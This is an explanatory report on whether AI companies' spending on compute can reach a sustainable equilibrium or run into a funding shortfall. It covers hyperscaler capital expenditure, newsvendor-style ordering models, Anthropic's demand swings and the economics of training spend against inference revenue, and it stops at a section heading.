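# Will AI companies' spending on computing reach an equilibrium or run out of money?

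## Who is paying for AI computing, and how much?

Artificial intelligence needs a great deal of computing power, which the industry calls compute. The term covers specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity they use, for example a rack of Nvidia processors running in an Amazon data centre. Companies use compute for training and inference. Training means building a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and includes the research experiments along the way. Inference means running the finished model for users, such as when ChatGPT answers a question.

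A small group of companies pays for most AI computing, and does so before anyone knows how much the capacity will earn. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets, much of it for AI. Revenue may grow enough to cover the spending, which could then settle at a level the companies can sustain. Or their plans may require more money than customers, investors and lenders are willing to provide.

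### The path of one dollar

A chatbot subscriber's payment goes first to an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab pays its staff and other costs, and spends a large part of its money on compute, most of which it rents. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains that when labs sign partnership deals, they buy reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage rather than buildings.

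AI labs usually rent computing power from a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Labs can also rent from a neocloud, a newer, smaller company such as CoreWeave that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out.

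The companies that rent out computing power then pay their own suppliers. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four biggest spenders. Most of the server money goes to chip designers, especially Nvidia, which pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make the chips. The rest of the spending goes to builders and equipment makers.

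The real chain has more branches than this. A business can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Bedrock, Amazon's inference service, in which case Amazon receives the payment first. Meta runs its own models and earns most of its money from advertising, so its chain doesn't include an outside lab. Google designs its own chips and has begun selling them as complete systems. A company can also hold more than one position in the chain. Amazon (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that had signed new agreements with its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), since July.

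When a firm's bills exceed its revenue from customers, investors and lenders cover the difference. Labs sell shares, while neoclouds borrow, often before their chips have earned anything. Hyperscalers used to pay from their own cash, but in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Some investors are also suppliers. Amazon, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic, whose models it sells.

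### How the spending appears in company accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years. Microsoft's purchase of a server is capex, while the electricity the server uses is a running cost. Accountants subtract the server's price from profit gradually over its useful life, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, but its depreciation charge for the quarter was only $8.4 billion. That difference is a large part of why Alphabet could report a profit of $26.2 billion in a quarter when it paid out more cash than it took in.

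Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings or raise money. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon generated $168.3 billion from operations and spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales of such assets and from incentives, so its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion.

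Neither figure includes compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity. The buyer often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Some run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The total is more than five times what Alphabet expects to spend on capital projects in 2026, but it covers a broader category that includes energy contracts and parts for chip systems that Alphabet will sell to others.

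### How much the firms spend

The four largest spenders' combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier and 22% higher than in the previous quarter. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures for each company, along with its guidance (official forecast) for 2026 as of January and October.

| Company | Spending, Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
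|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $210bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, but its $220 billion figure for the year includes only cash spending. D'Innocenzio (2026) pointed out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the annual figure also includes spending on robots and satellites. So the columns are not perfectly comparable, and some of the spending in them is not for AI.

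Spending has grown steeply since 2022. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, put the combined capital expenditure of the four firms and Oracle at $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025. For the four without Oracle, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gave $359 billion in 2025, based on Bloomberg's calculations, and $31 billion a decade earlier. Fitzgerald calculated that the four spent 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for 2024. The five firms' share of capital expenditure by the S&P 500, an index of 500 large listed American companies, rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), and analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028.

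Forecasts for 2027 pass $1 trillion, but they cover different groups of companies. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from five, which was above Wall Street's consensus when Sina Finance (2026) reported it in September. S&P Global Ratings adds SpaceX to the five, according to Gibson's (2026) *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, which adds four Chinese companies to the five instead of SpaceX. For recent spending, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* has the most consistent method. Because companies define capital expenditure differently, it counts cash purchases and new finance leases from their filings.

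| Estimate | Companies | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | – | $720–740bn (company guidance) | about $1tn |
| Epoch AI | The same four and Oracle | nearly $500bn | $770bn if the trend since 2023 held | – |
| Goldman Sachs, in Sina Finance | The same four and Oracle | – | $800bn | $1.2tn |
| S&P Global Ratings, in Gibson | The same four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | – | over $1.3tn |
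| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | about $465bn (implied by its growth rate) | $957bn | over $1.5tn |

TrendForce's implied 2025 total for nine companies is lower than Epoch AI's total for five. Only different definitions can explain this, so subtracting one row from another is a mistake.

Hyperscaler spending is also an imperfect measure of investment in AI. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at Goldman Sachs, tried to correct for this in an August 2026 paper, which 卜 summarised in *8000亿资本开支不是顶*. The usual total of roughly $800 billion for 2026 leaves out private companies and most foreign ones. But the hyperscalers were already spending over $150 billion a year before the AI boom, on things that had little to do with AI, and they build many of their data centres outside the United States. After adjusting for these factors,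 Briggs and Dong estimated AI investment in 2026 at $1.02 trillion worldwide and $581 billion within the United States. Two other methods, one using company profit forecasts and the other using national accounts and trade data, gave world totals of $1.06 trillion and $1.00 trillion, which supports the rough size of the estimate.

### The delay between ordering and using

A data centre takes years to start operating. The developer has to find land, obtain a grid connection, put up the building and install power and cooling equipment before installing the chips. Buyers also have to wait for the chips, and Axios reports that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon order from Nvidia years ahead.

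Meta committed to data centres in Texas and Louisiana years before its lease payments on them begin. Fitzgerald reports that by October 2026 Meta had agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost and then lease the two sites, with payments starting in 2028 for Texas and 2029 for Louisiana. Alphabet estimates in its accounts that its servers have a useful life of about six years and its data centres between seven and forty. If Meta fills the Louisiana site with new servers in 2029 and they also last six years, the commitment it had made by 2026 will pay off only if demand holds up until about 2035.

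Strong demand today does not show whether such a decision is sound. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said much the same. Their remarks are good evidence of demand for the capacity firms ordered a year or two earlier, but much weaker evidence that there will be demand for the far larger amount they are ordering now.

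If spending grows by 84% a year and every dollar takes two years to start earning, firms would be spending about $3.40 today for each dollar they spent on the capacity that is just starting to earn. With a one-year delay, the figure would be $1.84. The average delay is probably closer to one year, because chips account for most of the spending and are installed last. Either way, cash going out would exceed cash coming in for as long as the growth lasted, even if every project eventually paid for itself. At this stage, it would therefore be hard to tell such a build-out from one heading for large losses.

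### What equilibrium and funding shortfall mean

Spending on compute is in equilibrium when firms cover it from revenue and none of them would gain by spending much more or much less. Meta could pay for half-empty data centres out of its advertising revenue for years, but that would not be an equilibrium, because it would gain by building fewer. Spending can grow in equilibrium as long as revenue grows with it.

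A funding shortfall is a sum of money:

> funding shortfall = planned spending − cash from operations − what investors and lenders will supply on terms the firms can bear

For a lab that rents its compute, planned spending includes the rent, and cash from operations means the cash it has before paying that rent. If the result is above zero, someone has to cut the plan, postpone it or default on a contract. The terms of funding matter because a loan that costs more in interest than the data centre will earn only postpones the problem.

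A company can have negative free cash flow without a funding shortfall, as Alphabet did in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital expenditure of $51.4 billion exceeded its operating cash of $42.3 billion by $9.1 billion, but it then raised $41.1 billion from bond buyers and shareholders, more than four times the gap. A cut in spending doesn't prove there is a shortfall either. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion in October solely because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

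A fall in a company's share price does not show that its spending has reached an equilibrium or that it is running out of money, because shareholders bear the loss and the company's cash is unchanged. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares dropped by almost 13% on October 29, 2026, the worst trading day in its history, which erased $500 billion of market value. The shares fell partly because Google's search business grew more slowly, which is little evidence of whether data centres are profitable. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% the same evening, but the company kept its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026.

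Share prices still affect how much a company can raise by selling new shares. After a 13% fall, it has to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet can manage this because it can also borrow and draw on a very profitable business. But a prolonged fall could leave a lab that depends on selling shares to pay for its compute short of money, even if it had enough before.

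## Why buy computing power before the revenue exists?

A company that waits for customers before it orders computing power will have nothing to sell them for a year or two, so it has to order early and guess how much they will want. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how he makes that guess.

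Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because a data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, Amodei had to choose his capacity for late 2027 almost at once. He could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

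The gap in that example is $200 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion from investors by October 2026, so a single year's gap would exceed all of it. The gap could also be much larger. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027, far below the $800 billion in the example.

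A 20% error is fatal because the firm spends all its forecast revenue on compute. If it expected to earn $2 for each dollar of compute, it would order $500 billion, and revenue of $800 billion would cover that with $300 billion left over. Amodei described margins as the buffer between buying too much and buying too little. The example is therefore a good argument against spending all the forecast revenue on compute, but a weaker one against ordering early.

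### What happens when a lab buys too little

Anthropic soon had the opposite problem, too little computing power. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis, which means they roughly tripled in three months. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained about tighter usage limits and worse performance, and that some said they were cancelling. Software bugs caused part of the trouble. To add capacity, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. It then doubled many of the usage limits.

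A shortage also hurts research, because a lab can meet unexpected demand only by taking chips away from work on its next model. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a January 2026 paper on AI's place in the national accounts, adds that users may leave for competitors, including Chinese ones.

Growth then slowed. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Revenue would have grown about 37-fold in a year at the pace of the first increase, but only 4.4-fold at the pace of the second. The slower pace is below the fivefold growth that Amodei had described as ruinous for a firm that bet on tenfold growth. Anthropic was still ahead of a steady tenfold path, which would have risen from $10 billion a year in January to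 only about $42 billion by mid-August, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year. But anyone who had expected the spring's growth to continue into the autumn would have ordered far too much computing power.

### How much to order when demand is uncertain

The standard economic model for this kind of decision is the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one, and can't sell the leftovers tomorrow. Compute is similar because an unused hour on a chip can't be saved for later.

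Suppose a unit of capacity costs c, used or not, and earns r if a customer uses it. One more unit adds c to the bill for certain, but it earns r only if demand turns out to be high enough to need it. The firm should therefore keep adding units until r, multiplied by the chance that a customer will need the next one, has fallen to c. At that point the chance of needing it is c/r, and the chance of not needing it is:

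> best percentile of demand to cover = 1 − c/r = (r − c)/r

If a used unit earns twice its cost (r = 2c), the formula gives 1/2, so the firm should buy enough capacity to meet all demand half the time (the 50th percentile of demand). If it earns three times its cost (r = 3c), the formula gives 2/3, or the 67th percentile. A higher margin justifies a bigger order because each lost sale gives up more profit relative to the cost of an idle unit.

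Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Those figures would put the best order at about the 52nd percentile of forecast demand. This estimate is rough because the compute bill includes training, and the last unit a lab buys may earn much less than the average one.

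An AI firm may be able to resell spare capacity, and a customer it turns away may never come back. The simple formula leaves out both possibilities. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint*, a 2023 paper on ordering stock, gives a version that includes a resale value for leftover stock. If that value is s per unit, and each unit of unmet demand also costs the firm g in later business, the best percentile becomes (r − c + g)/(r − s + g). The table shows how much the percentile changes.

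| Assumption | Best percentile to cover |
|---|---|
| A used unit earns twice its cost | 50th |
| A used unit earns three times its cost | 67th |
| Twice its cost, and the firm can resell idle units at half cost | 67th |
| Twice its cost, and each unmet unit also loses two later years of profit | 75th |
| Twice its cost, but expensive borrowing adds a fifth to the cost | 40th |

The risk of bankruptcy reduces how much computing power a firm should buy. Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 400 units, and that a unit costs $1 and earns $2. Expected profit is highest if the firm orders 250 units, the 50th percentile of demand. But a firm with no savings that orders 250 can't pay its bill if demand falls below 125, which has a chance of about 8%. If it orders 200 instead, even the lowest possible demand brings in the $200 it owes, and its expected profit falls only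 from $175 to about $167.

The firm can remove all risk of failure by giving up about 5% of its expected profit. If bankruptcy would cost the owners a further $200 (a little over one year's expected profit) or more, the best order is 200 units, the 33rd percentile. For most companies, failure would cost much more than that. A firm that earns $3 per unit doesn't face this choice, because it can order 300 units, the 67th percentile, and still pay its bill in the worst case.

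Real demand for AI has a far wider range than this. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, a 2025 paper, calculates the best order for a seller who knows only the average and spread of demand and wants protection against the worst case. A seller who is averse enough to losses orders less than average demand. If the spread is large enough relative to the average, the best order is zero.

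Limited liability, by contrast, may lead shareholders to prefer a bigger gamble than is best for everybody, because if the company fails they lose at most what they invested, while its lenders and landlords bear the rest. Lenders know this and charge more to compensate. Epoch AI explains that they would ordinarily want a higher return from Anthropic than from Broadcom or Google, which have longer records and more varied sources of cash. The higher return raises c and reduces the amount of computing power the company orders.

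The model also assumes that the price of compute is fixed. If the whole industry orders too much, prices fall and spare capacity becomes hard to rent out, so r and s drop just when demand falls short of expectations. Reselling idle chips therefore protects a lab much less when the whole industry has ordered too much than when only that lab has.

### Why rivals push each other to buy more

Many executives think buying too little is the greater danger. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors on the company's second-quarter earnings call in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). His reason was that Alphabet could use the infrastructure widely and for a long time even if it had built too much (Kiplinger, *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*). Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, defended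 the spending in October 2026 by saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

Both executives were publicly defending their own companies' large budgets, so their remarks are not neutral evidence. But Pichai's view is easy to reconcile with Amodei's caution, because Pichai was talking about the risk "for us". Alphabet can move idle servers to search, YouTube or its cloud customers, which amounts to a high resale value, and a bad year for AI would not bankrupt it. Anthropic has no other large business. Under the same formula, it can be reasonable for Alphabet to buy for the 75th percentile and for a young lab to buy for the 33rd.

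Fear of competitors pushes spending higher. Dubach argues that if AI favours one or two winners, a company that slows down is betting that the change will be smaller than its competitors believe, and most boards won't take that bet. Amodei said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he was worried about the world's building plans but not about OpenAI's. Every company could say the same about its own plans, but if the total is too large, at least some of them must be wrong.

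Economists call the race to build first pre-emption. Suppose two labs can each build a data centre now, or wait a year and find out whether demand is strong. In this invented example, each expects a profit of $30 million if both wait, because they will then build only if demand is strong. If one builds now and the other waits, the early lab signs up the best customers and expects $40 million, while the late one expects $5 million. If both build now, each expects $10 million. Building now is more profitable whatever the other lab does ($40 million against $30 million if the other waits, and $10 million against $5 million if it builds). So both build, and each expects $10 million instead of the $30 million it would expect if both waited.

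Steven Grenadier, a finance economist, applied this reasoning to property developers in *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (1996). A developer would like to wait to see where demand is going, but a rival who builds first will take some of its tenants. Grenadier showed that this fear can lead rational developers to start a burst of construction even while demand is falling. Better forecasts would not prevent the resulting overbuilding.

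How well this applies to AI depends on what an early buyer can keep. It applies well to chips and grid connections, because once a buyer reserves a slot, nobody else can have it. Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors, and Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public) lists the risk that they will put their own needs first. A long contract is partly insurance against that. The reasoning applies less well to customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A lab that runs short of computing power can lose such customers quickly, but it also has a chance to win them back.

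Spending to keep up with a rival can be rational and still lose money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a June 2026 paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, makes this point about cloud companies, which might lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs if they stopped investing. If they all invest and none gains an advantage, each has spent money only to keep the position it already had.

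### Should anyone who expects very powerful AI buy far more?

Patel thought Amodei was too cautious about buying compute, given his beliefs. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning very large numbers of AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners at intellectual work. In February 2026, his hunch was that this was one or two years away. Patel argued that a company about to own such a workforce should want trillions of dollars of compute, because the world pays people roughly $50 trillion a year in wages. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion himself.

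Amodei replied that revenue might lag even if the technology arrived on time. He thought the delay could be one or two years, or at a stretch five, though he doubted it would be that long. A large company that wants to use Claude Code must complete legal, security and compliance checks, agree a budget and roll it out to thousands of developers. If a lab ordered computing power for mid-2027 and genius-level AI arrived in mid-2028, the lab would go bankrupt before it could benefit from being right.

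Patel had already called blaming slow adoption "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. He argued that companies hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, and that an AI can read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. If established companies didn't want the AI geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI.

Amodei also argued that spending more on training brings diminishing returns. He gave the example of a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the training share to 70% would put another $20 billion into training and give the lab 1.4 times as much training compute. If a model's performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gain would be only about 15% of what a tenfold increase would bring. Amodei thought the money might be better spent on serving customers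 or hiring engineers. He also said that there wasn't $10 trillion of compute available to buy for mid-2027. By his rough estimate, the industry was adding 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the roughly 300 gigawatts he projected for 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. The industry was therefore already heading for the sums Patel had in mind, even if no single lab could safely commit to spending that much.

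The argument about timing holds, and Patel's objection doesn't really answer it. Geniuses that start their own companies would still need months or years to earn enough to pay a trillion-dollar bill, and payments would be due every month. Anthropic's results in 2026 also support Amodei, even though adoption in the spring was much faster than he had planned for. Growth went from far above tenfold to well below it within two quarters, and a firm that has to order computing power a year or two ahead can't plan around swings like that without a wide margin for error.

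Buying too little computing power is also easier to repair than buying too much. When Anthropic ran short, it found a rival's data centre to rent within weeks. That was partly luck, since SpaceXAI had capacity to spare, but a lab that owes $1 trillion a year and earns $250 billion has no comparable remedy.

Diminishing returns are a weaker reason to limit spending. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Customers choose among competing models, so a small lead in quality can shift a lot of revenue. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. Nobody knows whether extra compute will keep bringing the same modest gains if AI systems take over much of the research.

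Amodei's caution is also hard to reconcile with his longer forecast. He told Patel that he could hardly imagine the industry failing to earn trillions of dollars by 2030. Someone who believes that should be willing to order a lot of computing power for 2029 and 2030, when a delay of a year or two would matter less. Anthropic has moved in that direction. In October 2026, Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Those contracts last up to 20 years, so they are much less dangerous than a bill of $1 trillion a year, but they are far less cautious than the approach Amodei described in February.

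A lab can reduce the danger by paying for capacity that it is free to give up. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes such a deal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. But SpaceX can leave too, and it would be most tempted to do so when compute was scarce and Anthropic needed it most. Most suppliers have little reason to offer labs such terms, because they have to pay for the buildings and chips whether or not the customer stays. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised its other suppliers regardless of how much its customers use.

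## Under what conditions would spending settle into an equilibrium?

A lab can safely take on bills it can't cancel if every dollar of computing power reliably brings in more than a dollar of revenue. For example, Amodei described a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers. In the version he gave Patel, customers pay $150 billion, so the lab has $50 billion left after paying for all its compute. Amodei made the numbers up, but he said they were roughly where he expected the industry's finances to be in a year or two.

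### When revenue covers the computing bill

The example turns into a general rule once letters replace the numbers. Let C be the lab's yearly spending on compute, s the share that goes to training, and k the revenue from each dollar of inference. The lab spends (1 − s)C on inference and earns k times that amount, so:

> surplus before other costs = k(1 − s)C − C

The surplus is positive only if k(1 − s) is greater than 1, which is the same as:

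> s < 1 − 1/k

The right-hand side is the gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. In the example k is 3, so the gross margin is about 67%, and the lab makes money as long as training takes less than that share of its compute budget. The table shows how changing one of the numbers affects a lab that has already committed to $100 billion of compute.

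| Case | Training share (s) | Revenue per inference dollar (k) | Revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example | 50% | $3.00 | $150bn | $50bn |
| The lab trains more | 70% | $3.00 | $90bn | −$10bn |
| Prices fall by a third | 50% | $2.00 | $100bn | $0 |
| Prices fall by half | 50% | $1.50 | $75bn | −$25bn |
| Customers want a third less than planned | 67% | $3.00 | $100bn | $0 |
| Customers want a third more than planned | 33% | $3.00 | $200bn | $100bn |

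Weak demand raises the training share because the lab gives its idle chips to researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or its own use. The lab earns no revenue from the chips it gives to researchers, but its bill is still $100 billion. Amodei thought this was the main reason a lab's results would swing. A lab that overestimates demand gets plenty of research and no profit, while one that underestimates it makes a profit but gets little research done.

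Gan also reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, free users and the company's own use of its models. If all of that counts as s, the lab has to earn more than $3.70 from each dollar of compute that serves paying customers to cover its compute bill. Anthropic evidently did so in the second quarter, when its revenue was about twice its entire compute bill.

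Salaries, marketing and other running costs make the condition harder to meet. If these costs take 20% of revenue, the surplus in Amodei's example falls from $50 billion to $20 billion, and the highest training share the lab can afford falls from 67% to 58%.

An equilibrium requires a surplus, but it also requires that no firm would gain by spending much more. If k stayed at 3 however much compute the lab bought, doubling its compute would double its surplus, so it would always have a reason to buy more. Spending can settle only if k falls as labs buy more, which could happen because extra training adds less and less to a model's value or because extra capacity pushes prices down.

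### How much compute should go to training?

Amodei argued that no lab would spend everything on training, because it would have no revenue and so couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. He argued that no lab would give up training entirely either, because it would fall behind and lose its customers.

Customers can leave quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. It followed each version's share of the marketplace's revenue, starting four weeks after launch. Among versions near the top in capability at launch, the typical one lost half its share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of what it lost.

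OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly. The market was also growing fast. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less in dollars than at the start, despite having a much smaller share of the market. A lab that stopped training while the market was growing this fast might not notice the damage until growth slowed.

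So the training share has to be above zero and below one, but that leaves a lot of room. Suppose that a 1% larger training budget raises the revenue from each dollar of inference by b%. The lab's revenue is then proportional to s^b × (1 − s), which is highest when:

> s = b/(1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the best training share is 20%. Amodei said the equilibrium was "not gonna be 10%, it's not gonna be 90%". In this simple version, that broad claim holds for any b between 1/9 and 9. His figure of 50%, which he offered only as an illustration, requires the much stronger assumption that b is 1, which means that doubling the training budget doubles what customers pay for each unit of inference.

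Amodei thinks training has roughly logarithmic returns, which would seem to make b small, but competition makes it larger. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if two otherwise identical models have the same price, the one that is one standard deviation more capable gets roughly fifteen times as much use.

But much of that extra business comes from other labs, so most of the gains cancel out if all the labs raise their training budgets together. Competition could therefore push the training share above the gross margin. Amodei told Patel that he thought the share would end up below the margin, but this forecast about the industry doesn't follow from the model.

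### Why every model can make money while the company loses it

The surplus formula describes a single year in which the lab's spending is steady. Labs have been increasing their training budgets so fast that a year's accounts mix the income from one model with the cost of a much larger one. In an example from Amodei, a lab trains a model for $1 billion, and the next year the model brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes $2 billion over its life, but the lab also spends $10 billion that same year on training the next one, so the company loses $7 billion for the year.

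Let m be the gross profit a model earns for each dollar spent on training it. In the example this is $4 billion minus $1 billion, divided by $1 billion, or 3. Let g be the number of times more the next model costs to train. Then, before other costs:

> company's profit = (m − g) × cost of training the model now on sale

A model pays for itself if m is greater than 1. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on AI and automation, states the same condition more formally. A supplier should train a model if the margin on each unit of use, multiplied by the model's expected lifetime use, at least covers the training cost. The company as a whole is profitable only if m is also greater than g.

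| Cost of the next model, compared with the current one | Company's profit, if the current model cost $1bn and m is 3 |
|---|---|
| 10 times | −$7bn |
| 5 times | −$2bn |
| 3 times | $0 |
| 2 times | $1bn |
| The same | $2bn |

In this example, training costs can keep growing and the losses will still end, as long as each new model costs less than three times as much to train as the one before it. The turnaround can be quick. If the lab trains models for $1 billion, $10 billion and then $20 billion in successive years, it loses $1 billion in the first year and $7 billion in the second. In the third, the $10 billion model earns $30 billion of gross profit, and the lab makes $10 billion, more than all its earlier losses.

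The result depends on m staying at 3, which means the $10 billion model has to earn ten times as much as the $1 billion one. If it earns only the same $3 billion, the lab never recovers the other $7 billion. Amodei described both outcomes to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* in August 2025. Either training budgets grow until models can't get any larger and the lab becomes a large, very profitable business, or models stop improving first and the lab takes a one-time loss on the last one. His figures in that conversation, which *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes, were less favorable. Leaving out running costs, each model earned twice its training cost, while the next model cost ten times as much to train. Training costs would then have to grow less than twofold from one model to the next before the company broke even.

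The only detailed test of whether a real model paid for itself found that it did not. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates the finances of everything OpenAI sold from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion of gross profit. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. That puts m at 0.4, below the 1 that a model needs to pay for itself and far below the 3 in Amodei's example.

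The estimate is rough, because some of that $5 billion went on research that will also help later models, and some earlier research helped GPT-5. But the gap is large. Even a gross margin of 45%, the top of the range Sevilla and colleagues considered plausible, would raise m only to about 0.54. Much of the gap comes from GPT-5's short life. At the same monthly profit, it would have needed ten months as the main model to earn back the $5 billion.

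Anthropic did better in 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter according to Mowshowitz, so a lab can make a profit while still growing fast. This is only weak evidence that the industry is near equilibrium, because Amodei says a lab makes a profit when it has bought too little compute, and Anthropic had been short of compute for much of the year.

It is harder to say whether training budgets are growing faster than they should. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, worked out how much a profit-seeking lab with no competitors should spend on training as chips and methods improve. In their model, each customer starts paying once the AI is good enough for their needs, so the most profitable budget depends on how many new customers each improvement brings in. Under their default assumption, in which the value of improvements tails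 off logarithmically, that budget can grow by at most a factor of 4.1 a year. If value rises in proportion to quality, the limit is a factor of 7.6.

Hao and Merrill compared these limits with actual growth of five times a year and concluded that labs were overspending under the default assumption. But the fivefold figure measures growth in computing operations, while the limits apply to growth in spending. By their figures, a dollar bought 1.37 times as many operations each year, so training bills grew only about 3.6-fold, which is within both limits. Their warning about chips is more convincing. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the limits would fall to 3 and 4.7 times a year, and a lab that kept increasing its operations fivefold each year would exceed both because its bills would also grow fivefold. The paper acknowledges that competition could change all of these numbers.

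### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

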